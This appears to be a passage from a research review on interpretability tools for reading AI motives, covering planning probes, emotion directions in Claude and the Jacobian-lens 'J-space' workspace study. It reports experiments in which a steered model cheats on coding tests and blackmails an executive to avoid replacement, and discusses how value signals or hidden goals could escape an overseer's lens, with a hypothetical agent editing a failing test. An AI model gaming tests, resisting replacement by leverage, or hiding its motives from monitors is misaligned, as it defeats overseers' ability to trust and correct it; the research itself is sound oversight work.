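The study also gives a small example of an overseer's problem. Mini and colleagues identified circuits for the cheese, the goal the designers intended, but not for the corner, the goal that training had left by accident. Because the cheese circuits are redundant, someone who found and deleted the 11 channels couldn't assume that the network had stopped seeking cheese.

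### Plans held square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning, a more elaborate target than the location of a signal. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent is model-free, but its recurrent layers let it process a position several times before it moves.

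Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent plans, it should represent, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each. They trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activations, to read these from the agent's internal state at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well barely helped, so the agent keeps each piece of the plan at the square it concerns. All three layers contained the plan.

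Together, the squares form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples the agent extends a route forward from a box or backward from a target. In others it starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the routes became more accurate, as you'd expect if it was using the time to search.

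To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers built levels with a short path, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's internal state at squares on the short path, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long path. The agent then completed the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect about 30% of the time, though this varied a lot between vectors. Rerouting a box was harder, succeeding in 56% of cases in the first layer and 81% in the third, compared with 32% and 4% for random vectors.

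That is good evidence that the plan guides the agent's moves. But a plan results from a preference between routes, and the probes don't read that preference. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it evaluates its plans, and their evidence for evaluation is mostly examples in which the agent drops a bad route for a better one. Whatever in the network makes the agent choose the short path over the long one is still unidentified. An overseer who could read the plan would know where the box was going before the agent pushed it, but might not know why the agent had chosen that target or what it would choose on a board with different options.

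The result may also depend on the kind of agent and game. Each part of the Sokoban agent's internal state corresponds to a square on the board, so the researchers knew where to look. They also report evidence of planning in a second kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Researchers looking for a plan to mislead someone in a language model would have no board layout to guide them.

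### Emotion directions in Claude

The most detailed evidence about motive-like states in language models concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotions such as desperation and calm, and whether these change its behavior. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

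They started with 171 emotion words. For each one, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, with instructions never to use the word or a direct synonym. They recorded the model's residual stream as it processed each story, averaged the recordings for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction in the residual stream for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". They also removed from these directions the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, in case the directions had picked up something unrelated to emotion. Another study of emotion in language models, *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, similarly keeps all emotion words out of its input texts.

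The directions respond to meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" reading rose in the later layers, although only one digit had changed and the user still sounded happy.

These states are close to motivational signals because they affect the model's preferences. The researchers had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a chess-style rating, based on how often the model preferred it. They then steered the model by adding a direction to its residual stream while it read about an activity. Adding the "blissful" direction raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half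 the time over an equally rated one would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

### Did the text show why the model cheated?

Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job. Across seven tasks, it cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% when they steered it strongly towards it. It cheated about 65% of the time when they suppressed "calm" and about 10% when they increased it.

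In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than Python can. It normally cheated 30% of the time, but it cheated every time with a moderate push towards "desperate" and never with an equal push away from it. The test lists were evenly spaced, so it usually cheated by checking a few entries and applying a formula that would give wrong answers for most other lists.

The researchers steered one run towards "desperate" and found no clear sign of desperation in its text. The model reasoned calmly about the tests and wrote its shortcut. When they suppressed "calm" instead, the model also cheated, but its text was full of capital letters and interruptions, and it asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. The model could therefore cheat with or without visible agitation, depending on which direction they changed.

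This result is limited, because the cheating was visible in both runs and anyone who read the code carefully could have caught it. The text left out the state that had made cheating more likely, which matters if an overseer hopes to act before the model cheats or wants to know whether it would cheat elsewhere. The researchers had also added the extra desperation themselves. A state might go unmentioned in a model's text when someone adds it from outside but be mentioned when it arises naturally.

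In one unsteered run, the "desperate" reading rose as the model's attempts kept failing and dropped after the shortcut passed the tests. This fits the steering results, but the correlation alone can't show that the rising signal caused the cheating.

A second experiment tested blackmail. The model played an assistant that learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of the model, because the final one was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering it moderately towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it away from "desperate" or towards "calm" lowered it to zero. In this experiment the text often did show the state, with the model reasoning frantically about its survival.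 So neither experiment supports a general rule about whether such a state will appear in the model's writing.

The effects look more specific than the general damage that complicates the value-neuron deletions, because opposite pushes produced opposite behaviour and the steered model could still write working code and careful emails. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. A little added anger increased blackmail, but a lot of it led the model to tell the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage.

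An overseer would have difficulty using these readings because the directions aren't specific to the assistant. The model uses the same directions for a character in a story, a user, and itself, though it represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. A high "desperate" reading could mean that the model is about to cut corners or that its input contains an eviction notice.

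The signals also come and go. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text and don't reveal a lasting mood, so an overseer who sampled them only occasionally could miss an important one. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a classifier that would detect a speaker's emotion all the time, including when the speaker was hiding it. In the kind of dialogue it had been trained on, it picked the correct hidden emotion out of 15 possibilities 76% of the time, but on ordinary documents it responded mostly to passages with little emotional content. If the model does keep a lasting state, it may hold that state in a form this classifier couldn't read, or look it up from earlier text only when needed.

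As with the value neurons, reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created the emotion directions. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model largely acquired them while learning to predict human writing. Later training changed when they become active. When the assistant was about to respond, directions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" became more active, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" became less active. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions could teach it to conceal the underlying states. In both studies, training on rewards appears to have reused existing signals, so an overseer who looks only for what that training added could miss them.

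### Which grades of access the studies reached

Xu and colleagues showed that the signal in value neurons can be decoded. Deleting those neurons produced evidence that the model uses the signal, but didn't establish it. The signal in dopamine neurons can also be decoded, and the search experiment adds only that people can use the decoded signal. The models' poor ratings of their own confidence suggest that the signal is often not reported.

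The cheese location and the Sokoban plan can both be decoded from the agents' networks, and both causally influence their moves, though neither is quite a motive. These agents can only output moves, so they cannot report anything.

The emotion directions are decodable and causally used, and the model's text sometimes reveals them. They come closest to looking globally accessible, since the same direction can affect the model's stated preferences, the code it writes and whether it resorts to blackmail. But steering shows how the network responds to a signal added from outside, often at a greater strength than would occur naturally. None of these studies swapped a state the model had produced itself for another and checked whether its behavior on many unrelated tasks changed to match.

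## How is global accessibility measured in a language model?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers swapped internal states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several related models had produced themselves, and checked how many kinds of behaviour changed. They began with speech because it is easy to check, looking for states that enable the model to say a particular word. They then tested whether the model used the same states for anything else.

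### From an internal state to a list of words

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a small change to the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the model's final state, the vector used to pick the next token, at that position and at later ones. When the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the shift, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe the relationship. Each entry is the amount one number in the final state changes per unit of change in one number of the earlier state.

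A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up two things: what the state generally disposes the model to say, and what the model happens to be doing with it in that text. To isolate the general disposition, the researchers average over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, over each position $t$ where the nudge could happen, and over each position $t'$ at or after it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

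Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final state at position $t'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. This gives one matrix per layer, which the researchers compute once and then apply to any state they want to read:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ takes the place of all the remaining layers. "Norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before producing output. $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns a final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Sorting the tokens by these numbers gives a ranked list, and the tokens at the top are the ones that this state would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

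Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens, an older method that treats every intermediate state as if it were the final one. *J-Space* (2026), an online tutorial, compares it with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers examined show mostly filler such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and tops the list from layer 22 to layer 24, and then "legs" and "claws" replace it.

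Counting effects on later words, as well as on the next one, matters a lot. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three assessments of the work that Anthropic invited. In one of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By the time a model has processed "Jordan", it has retrieved basketball, Chicago and its other information about him. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it could easily come up later, so a method that considers later words has a better chance of finding it.

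The same matrices let researchers edit a state. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$, called a lens vector, is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. To swap "soccer" for "rugby", the researchers measure how much of each vector the state contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. A state with 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby" would then have 1 unit of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby".

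### What counts as inside the J-space

Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, which makes it hard to say which states belong to the lens. For example, suppose the stream had two dimensions and the vocabulary had three words, with lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). You could reach any point in the plane by adding non-negative multiples of two of these vectors, so defining lens states as combinations of lens vectors would not rule out any state.

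The researchers therefore limit how many vectors a combination may use. They define the J-space at each layer as the set of states that positive amounts of at most $k$ lens vectors can produce:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; c_i \ge 0,\; |S| \le k\Big\}$$

where $v_i$ is the lens vector for token $i$, $c_i$ is its amount, and $S$ is the small set of tokens in use. They usually set $k$ no higher than 25. In the toy version with $k = 1$, the J-space is just three rays leading out from the origin. The nearest point in it to the state (3, 1) is (3, 0), which is that state's J-space component, and the remainder is (0, 1). So a state is rarely wholly inside or outside the J-space. It has a part that a few words can account for and a part that they can't.

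The J-space component makes up 90% of the toy state's squared length, but it is only a small part of Claude's residual stream. At every layer the researchers measured, it explained at most 10% of the variance, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions or information. A small component can have large effects if later layers respond to it strongly.

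The figure of 25 comes from a similar comparison. The researchers rebuilt each state by adding lens vectors and stopped when another vector helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 vectors, although the number varied with the text.

Claude may have fewer than 25 separate ideas in mind, because one word can bring related words onto the lens list. After it had read only "shark", the list also contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers then gave it lists of 80 words and checked, at each comma, which of them ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the middle of the network. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had already read ranked that high, and only one or two did at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared by the time the model had read the first few,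 including words it hadn't reached yet. It seems to have been representing the category through its member words. When the list moved from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared after a single colour.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of global workspace theory, consider 25 high compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. They think redundancy among tokens inflates the count. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out that the true number could be higher because the lens can't count concepts that have no token of their own. Both could be right, in which case 25 fairly describes the lens readings but is a poor estimate of the model's capacity.

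### How widely the contents spread

The J-space has this kind of content only in a band of layers, from about 38 to 92 on a depth scale of 0 to 100. The layers before the band are noisy, and in the layers after it the word lists turn into predictions of the next token. Within the band, a concept at the top of the list tends to stay there across neighbouring positions, as a topic would.

Because these measurements all rely on the lens, layer 38 might only be where the lens starts to work. To check this without the lens, the researchers gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", filling the blank with a numerical blend of two country names that they varied from entirely one country to entirely the other. In the early layers, the internal state changed gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and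 switched abruptly between them at some threshold. So something in the model does change around that depth, regardless of what the lens can read in earlier layers.

The abrupt flip also resembles what neuroscientists call ignition, in which content enters the brain's workspace either fully or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed a similar test after reading an early draft. They think the result suggests a system with limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

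The tenfold response of MLP blocks to lens vectors also develops within the band. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a factor of about a hundred for some parts of the network, but that factor describes how many components connect to a J-space pattern. The tenfold figure measures how strongly a block responds.

The researchers also measured these responses for directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break internal states into many features. The features most closely aligned with the J-space got the strongest responses. In the early part of the band, they got stronger responses than the lens vectors, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens only partly captures the model's real workspace.

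Attention heads carry content between positions. The researchers scored each head on how strongly and how faithfully it passes on lens vectors. A faithful head passes on "dog" as "dog", not as "cat". They call the top 1% of heads in the band broadcast heads. The best equivalent heads they found for other kinds of direction, including a randomly rotated copy of the lens vectors, scored clearly lower.

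Removing the broadcast heads disrupted the J-space much more than ordinary prediction. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens words remained, compared with 86% when the researchers removed the same number of random heads. The model's preferred next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they removed random heads. In another test, the researchers added a concept's lens vector to the stream while the model read a question about whether anyone had planted a thought in it. The model named the planted concept 54% of the time normally and 9% of the time without the broadcast heads.

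Butlin and colleagues find the evidence about these heads inconclusive. The scores are averages over many lens vectors, so a head could rank highly even if it passes on only part of the J-space well.

Connections like these show only that many components could use a state. A more direct test is to change the state once and ask different questions. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the J-space, Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If Claude had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one swap should not have changed all three answers.

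But the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials (40%) across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures were cases where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace, or it represents them inside it along directions that don't match the number tokens. So the evidence for a shared representation is strong for some concepts and weak for others.

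### Where the model's reports come from

Global accessibility also covers verbal reports. To test these, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens list just before Claude answered, and when they replaced it with "rugby", Claude said rugby. But the same information might also exist outside the J-space, in a form that would change the answer equally well.

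They therefore built a representation of each concept without the lens. They recorded the model's state just before it responded to "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted its average state for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then scaled both parts to the same size and tested whether each could replace the model's choice in the naming task with another item from the same category.

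| What the researchers swapped | Trials with the new item in the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| The J-space component of the concept | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space, possibly because later layers reconstruct the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the effect of the remainder fell to zero.

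The gap between 59% and 5% on the naming task is partly built in, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The country swaps are better evidence of wide access, because nothing in the lens's construction guarantees that exchanging "France" for "China" will also change the model's answer about the continent. The naming result still matters to an overseer because it shows that a concept can take up a large part of the model's internal state, while nearly all of that part lies outside the J-space and has almost no effect on what the model reports.

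### A set, a stream or a workspace?

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that the model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use flexibly. A stronger claim is that these form a single stream, with shared machinery that controls what enters and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream works as global workspace theory describes, by connecting specialised modules and sending the same content to all of them.

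The researchers think the evidence for a privileged set is strong, but they see only signs of a stream, such as the limited capacity and the broadcast heads. Different kinds of content might become accessible through different mechanisms, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. The lens would still find all of this content because each kind makes some word more likely. The researchers say they haven't shown the strongest claim, that the rest of Claude consists of distinct modules.

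Almost all of these measurements used ordinary concepts such as countries, sports and animals. If everything accessible goes through a single stream, the results probably also apply to motives such as preferences. Otherwise, a preference could follow a route that none of these experiments examined.

Dehaene and Naccache are more convinced. They call the work a landmark in consciousness research and accept that the J-space makes information globally available in their sense. The differences they list between the J-space and the brain are mostly physical. Besides the lack of feedback loops, they note that the brain is thought to have dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections, while the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else.

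### Trying the lens on open models

All of the main results come from Anthropic's own models, so it matters whether others can reproduce them. Nanda and two collaborators built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before the study came out. He considers the core claims replicated, and was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory. The individual experiments were more mixed:

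| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping | Weak but positive effect |
| Separate bands of layers | Present but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Intermediate steps in another language | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Weak, and swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
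| Planning rhymes, and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The result on two-step questions may have a simpler explanation. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first identify France and then look up its capital. But if its representations of "France" and "Paris" are similar enough, swapping the country may work only because it also partly swaps the city. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. Nanda thinks it may be correct for Qwen, because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. He attributes the failures on rhymes and arithmetic to possible mistakes by his team or to a weaker model. The failures could also mean that some of the findings don't carry over to other models.

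Computing requirements are unlikely to stop an overseer from using the lens. Tests in the original study suggest that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000, and Nanda's team used 25. The team built a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight high-end chips, though they didn't check it very thoroughly. Anthropic has released its code, and the Neuronpedia website hosts a demonstration on open models.

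Nanda expects the lens to be better at suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than at confirming them. He also expects many false positives, some from the method itself and some from people reading too much into a list of words.

### Signals the lens could miss

The lens can only show concepts that have a single token, so its coverage depends on the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and someone has to notice that they belong together. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases. Nanda's team found that tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences such as puns. Steering the model away from those tokens made it less likely to get the joke. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have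 something similar but no single token for it, so the lens can't show it.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate, which an overseer needs to know to identify the model's motives. If "shutdown", "user" and "prevent" appear together, the model might want to stop the user from shutting it down, or it might expect the user to prevent a shutdown.

The researchers also don't know what makes a representation enter the J-space. The task affects it, as with the count of characters in a line. In a similar test, Claude correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked what part of speech would come next. Without knowing the mechanism, an overseer can't predict when a motive would enter the J-space.

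Averaging could hide a signal in another way, which a made-up example shows most easily. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers. The first represents dogs. The second is a bare value signal, positive when the model's current plan looks good and negative when it looks bad. The final state also has two numbers, which set the scores for "dog" and "yes". Half of all prompts ask "Shall we go on?" and half ask "Shall we stop?" The first number raises the score for "dog" equally in both. The value signal raises the score for "yes" by 1 per unit when the question is about going on, and lowers it by 1 per unit when the question is about stopping:

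$$J_{\text{go on}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{stop}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{average}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the state (2, 3), the value signal adds 3 to the score for "yes" when the question is about continuing and subtracts 3 when it is about stopping, so it pushes the answer toward the plan in both cases. But the averaged matrix turns (2, 3) into (2, 0). The lens shows "dog" and nothing about value, and would show the same if the signal were 300 or −300.

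This signal is not local either, since the model uses it for both kinds of question and it affects the model's output. In a larger model, a signal like this could meet the definition of global accessibility and still be missing from the J-space.

A real signal for "good" or "bad" might behave like this because it doesn't consistently make any particular word more likely. The concept of France makes "France" and "Paris" more likely in most contexts, but whether a favourable evaluation makes "yes", "stop" or "left" more likely depends on which option the model is considering. The effects needn't cancel completely. If the effect on a word were +1 in 60% of contexts and −1 in the other 40%, the average would be 0.2, which might be too small to bring the word near the top of the list.

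There are reasons to think some value signals would show up anyway. A model might associate a good evaluation with "great" and a bad one with "unfortunately" whatever the question is, so those effects wouldn't cancel out across questions. It might also form a second, verbal representation of the evaluation when a task requires one.

Researchers could look for signals whose effects cancel out across contexts by measuring how much each direction's effect varies, as well as its average. In the example, the value signal's effect on "yes" averages 0, but the square of that effect averages 1. In a real model, this search would also find many directions whose effects change for ordinary reasons, such as whether a sentence contains "not". The search would not match any of these directions to a word, so someone would still have to work out what each one represents.

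## Which decisions depend on globally accessible states?

Researchers can use the accessible states the lens finds to test what a task relies on, even though it may miss some. They pick a piece of information that several tasks need, change it in the J-space, and see which answers change. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies this test to facts about a text, hidden reasoning steps, and a choice that looks a little like a response to reward.

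### The same information in different tasks

The Spanish passage described earlier came from a set of eight passages, and the fixed-width text came from a set of eleven. The researchers tested several more tasks on each, making the same swaps as before. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" and counts in the forties with counts in the sixties.

| Task | Claude's answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
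| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |
| Say how long the line is | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line's length | F | S |
| Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks at about the right column | No change |

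The other passages showed much the same pattern. Claude's answers about the language followed the swap on nearly every trial, but its continuations rarely did.

To give the first letter of the line's length, Claude has to find the count, turn it into a word and output only its first letter. Yet number tokens appeared at more positions in the lens during this task than when Claude simply stated the count. The count seems to enter the J-space when the model has to do something unusual with it, whether or not it will say the number.

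The question about switching languages is more surprising because Claude answers it in words, yet the swap still has no effect. The researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If Claude had checked that sentence against the language named in the J-space, changing "Spanish" to "French" there should have made the sentence seem to belong, but Claude still noticed the switch. It may detect the mismatch through a local signal and make only the result available for its answer.

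The researchers swapped the line count at every position in the prompt, but they swapped the language only at the words of the question. The passage kept its original representation of Spanish, which the model could still access through attention. The language result is therefore weaker evidence that continuing a text can bypass the J-space than the line-width result is.

### Questions with a hidden step

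Two-hop questions depend on a step that the question doesn't name. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude first has to identify a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unnamed step for a random alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

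The hidden step can also be a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. A planned rhyme is closer to a goal than the hidden step "spider" is, since the model chooses earlier words to reach it. But the couplet had to rhyme. The independent team that tested the lens on Qwen also couldn't reproduce this result.

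A usable copy of the hidden step might also exist outside the J-space. As in the naming task, the researchers checked for this by building a representation of each concept without the lens and testing its J-space component and the remainder separately. This time they built it from prompts that varied in how they hinted at the concept and what they asked about it. The J-space component explained roughly 10% to 15% of the variance. The table gives the results for 90 questions.

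| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The remainder has a much larger effect here than in the naming task, but again it seems to work mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space. Claude might have answered the last 6%, about five questions out of 90, through a local route or through a part of its workspace that the lens doesn't capture.

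### Removing most of the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They kept the vectors for any of the ten words Claude was most likely to say next, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning without stopping it from speaking.

With the widest range, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed far less. Where they changed, Claude usually stayed fluent but lost track of something it had inferred. In one passage, it could no longer use the nationality of the botanist behind a species name and gave a more generic continuation.

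The researchers also tested Claude on 14 tasks. It did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and extracting an answer from a passage. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at answering two-hop and trivia questions, solving analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translating, summarizing, and writing sonnets.

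Maths problems fell in between. The ablation did much less harm when Claude wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think this is because the model doesn't have to hold a step in the J-space once it has written it down. If Claude has written "that leaves 42 apples", later computations can get the 42 from the text.

These results don't divide neatly into habit and reasoning. Trivia questions often need only one fact, as do many multiple-choice questions, yet the ablation harmed performance only on trivia. Recognising a listed answer may be easier than producing it. The results are also harder to interpret because the researchers left some words in place. In a sentiment task, the judgement and the answer can be the same word, such as "positive", so the ablation wouldn't remove it. The model may therefore have used the J-space to hold its answer even in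 tasks that the ablation didn't harm.

The researchers suggest that "automatic", for a language model, could be defined as whatever doesn't need the J-space. This risks circularity, because automatic behaviour could then bypass the J-space by definition, whatever experiments find, and an overseer couldn't use the definition to predict which behaviours will be automatic. The researchers more usefully propose that the model needs the J-space when a result has to reach whichever operation the context calls for. They don't know how general this rule is, and say they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will follow it.

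Avoiding a concept seems to depend on the workspace. The researchers gave Claude 63 sentences that each implied something without naming it. For example, one sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and Claude was asked to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace band hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to. But when Claude was asked for a different country, the removal made it about five times as likely to say "France". Removing another item from the same category had a smaller effect. When the researchers removed "France" from the late part of the band instead, Claude became less likely to say it under either instruction.

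This result gives some reason to think that an agent deliberately hiding a goal would have to represent the goal somewhere accessible, if only to avoid mentioning it. But the experiment tested avoidance on instruction, with a new concept each time. An agent trained repeatedly not to mention one particular thing might be able to avoid it without representing it in an accessible state.

### A choice after a good or bad outcome

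The study contains one experiment that resembles a decision driven by reward. Claude read a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and answer with a single character. Claude chose A again when told the outcome had made it happy and switched to B when told it had made it sad.

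The prompt mentioned both strategies, but the lens mostly showed the one that fitted the outcome. "Repeat" and "continuation" appeared after a happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after a sad one. The researchers then replaced each prompt's strategy in the J-space with the other prompt's, and Claude's choice flipped to B after a happy outcome and A after a sad one.

In this experiment, Claude read a sentence about being happy. It received no reward for choosing A, and the choice didn't change its weights, so the experiment doesn't show a reward signal, in the sense that matters here, passing through the workspace. A person could do the task equally well for a stranger. If someone says that their last choice made them happy and asks whether to repeat it, you can say "repeat" without feeling anything about A.

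The lens also read a strategy, which comes later than an evaluation. If Claude handles the task in stages, it takes in the outcome, judges it as good or bad, picks a strategy and then picks a letter. Swapping "repeat" for "switch" shows that the letter depends on a strategy held in the J-space. The swap would have the same effect whether the judgement is also in the J-space or in a local circuit that puts only "repeat" there.

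The wording of the task may also have brought the strategy into the J-space, because the researchers asked Claude to consider repeating or switching, which is close to asking it to think in those words. The line-width experiments show how much the wording of a question can matter. An agent that had learned to prefer A through thousands of rewarded choices might pick A without representing "repeat".

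In a closer test, researchers could reward a model for choosing one of two equally good suppliers, never describe the preference in words, and then give it ordinary purchasing tasks. During these tasks, they could remove three groups of words from the J-space, one group at a time: the supplier's name, words for good and bad, and words for repeating. If the model still favoured the same supplier after each removal, the learned preference would probably be working through something other than those words in the J-space.

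### Does flexible pursuit of a goal need an accessible goal?

These experiments suggest an argument that important motives, at least, would have to be globally accessible. Suppose an agent wants a certain supplier to win contracts and can help it through 20 kinds of task, such as writing emails, editing spreadsheets and scheduling meetings. If the workspace held a shared representation of that goal, any circuit that reads the workspace could use it, even in a task that training never covered. Otherwise, training would have to build the preference into each kind of task separately, and the preference would not carry over to new ones.

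The country swaps support the first half of this argument, since a single change altered the answers to several kinds of question. The two-hop results support the second half, since Claude mostly fails to combine facts this way when its J-space is disrupted. If pursuing a goal in an unfamiliar situation requires combining facts in the same way, the goal should have to pass through the J-space too.

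"Goal" can mean either a description of the outcome, such as the supplier winning the contract, or whatever makes the agent favour that outcome. The description may have to be globally accessible so that the agent can work out how to bring about the outcome in a new setting. But the evaluation that makes the agent favour the outcome can be a local signal that takes input from the workspace and affects what happens next, even if the agent can never report it.

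Suppose an agent with a failing test could fix the code, ask for more time or edit the test. Each plan enters the workspace as the agent considers it, and a local circuit scores the three at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The circuit strengthens the highest-scoring plan, so the agent edits the test. This can work for plans the agent has never considered before, because the circuit reads whatever is in the workspace. The score controls the workspace's contents but isn't part of them, like the signals thought to select what enters human consciousness. An overseer reading the workspace would therefore see "edit the test" but not the 0.8 or which features of the plan produced it.

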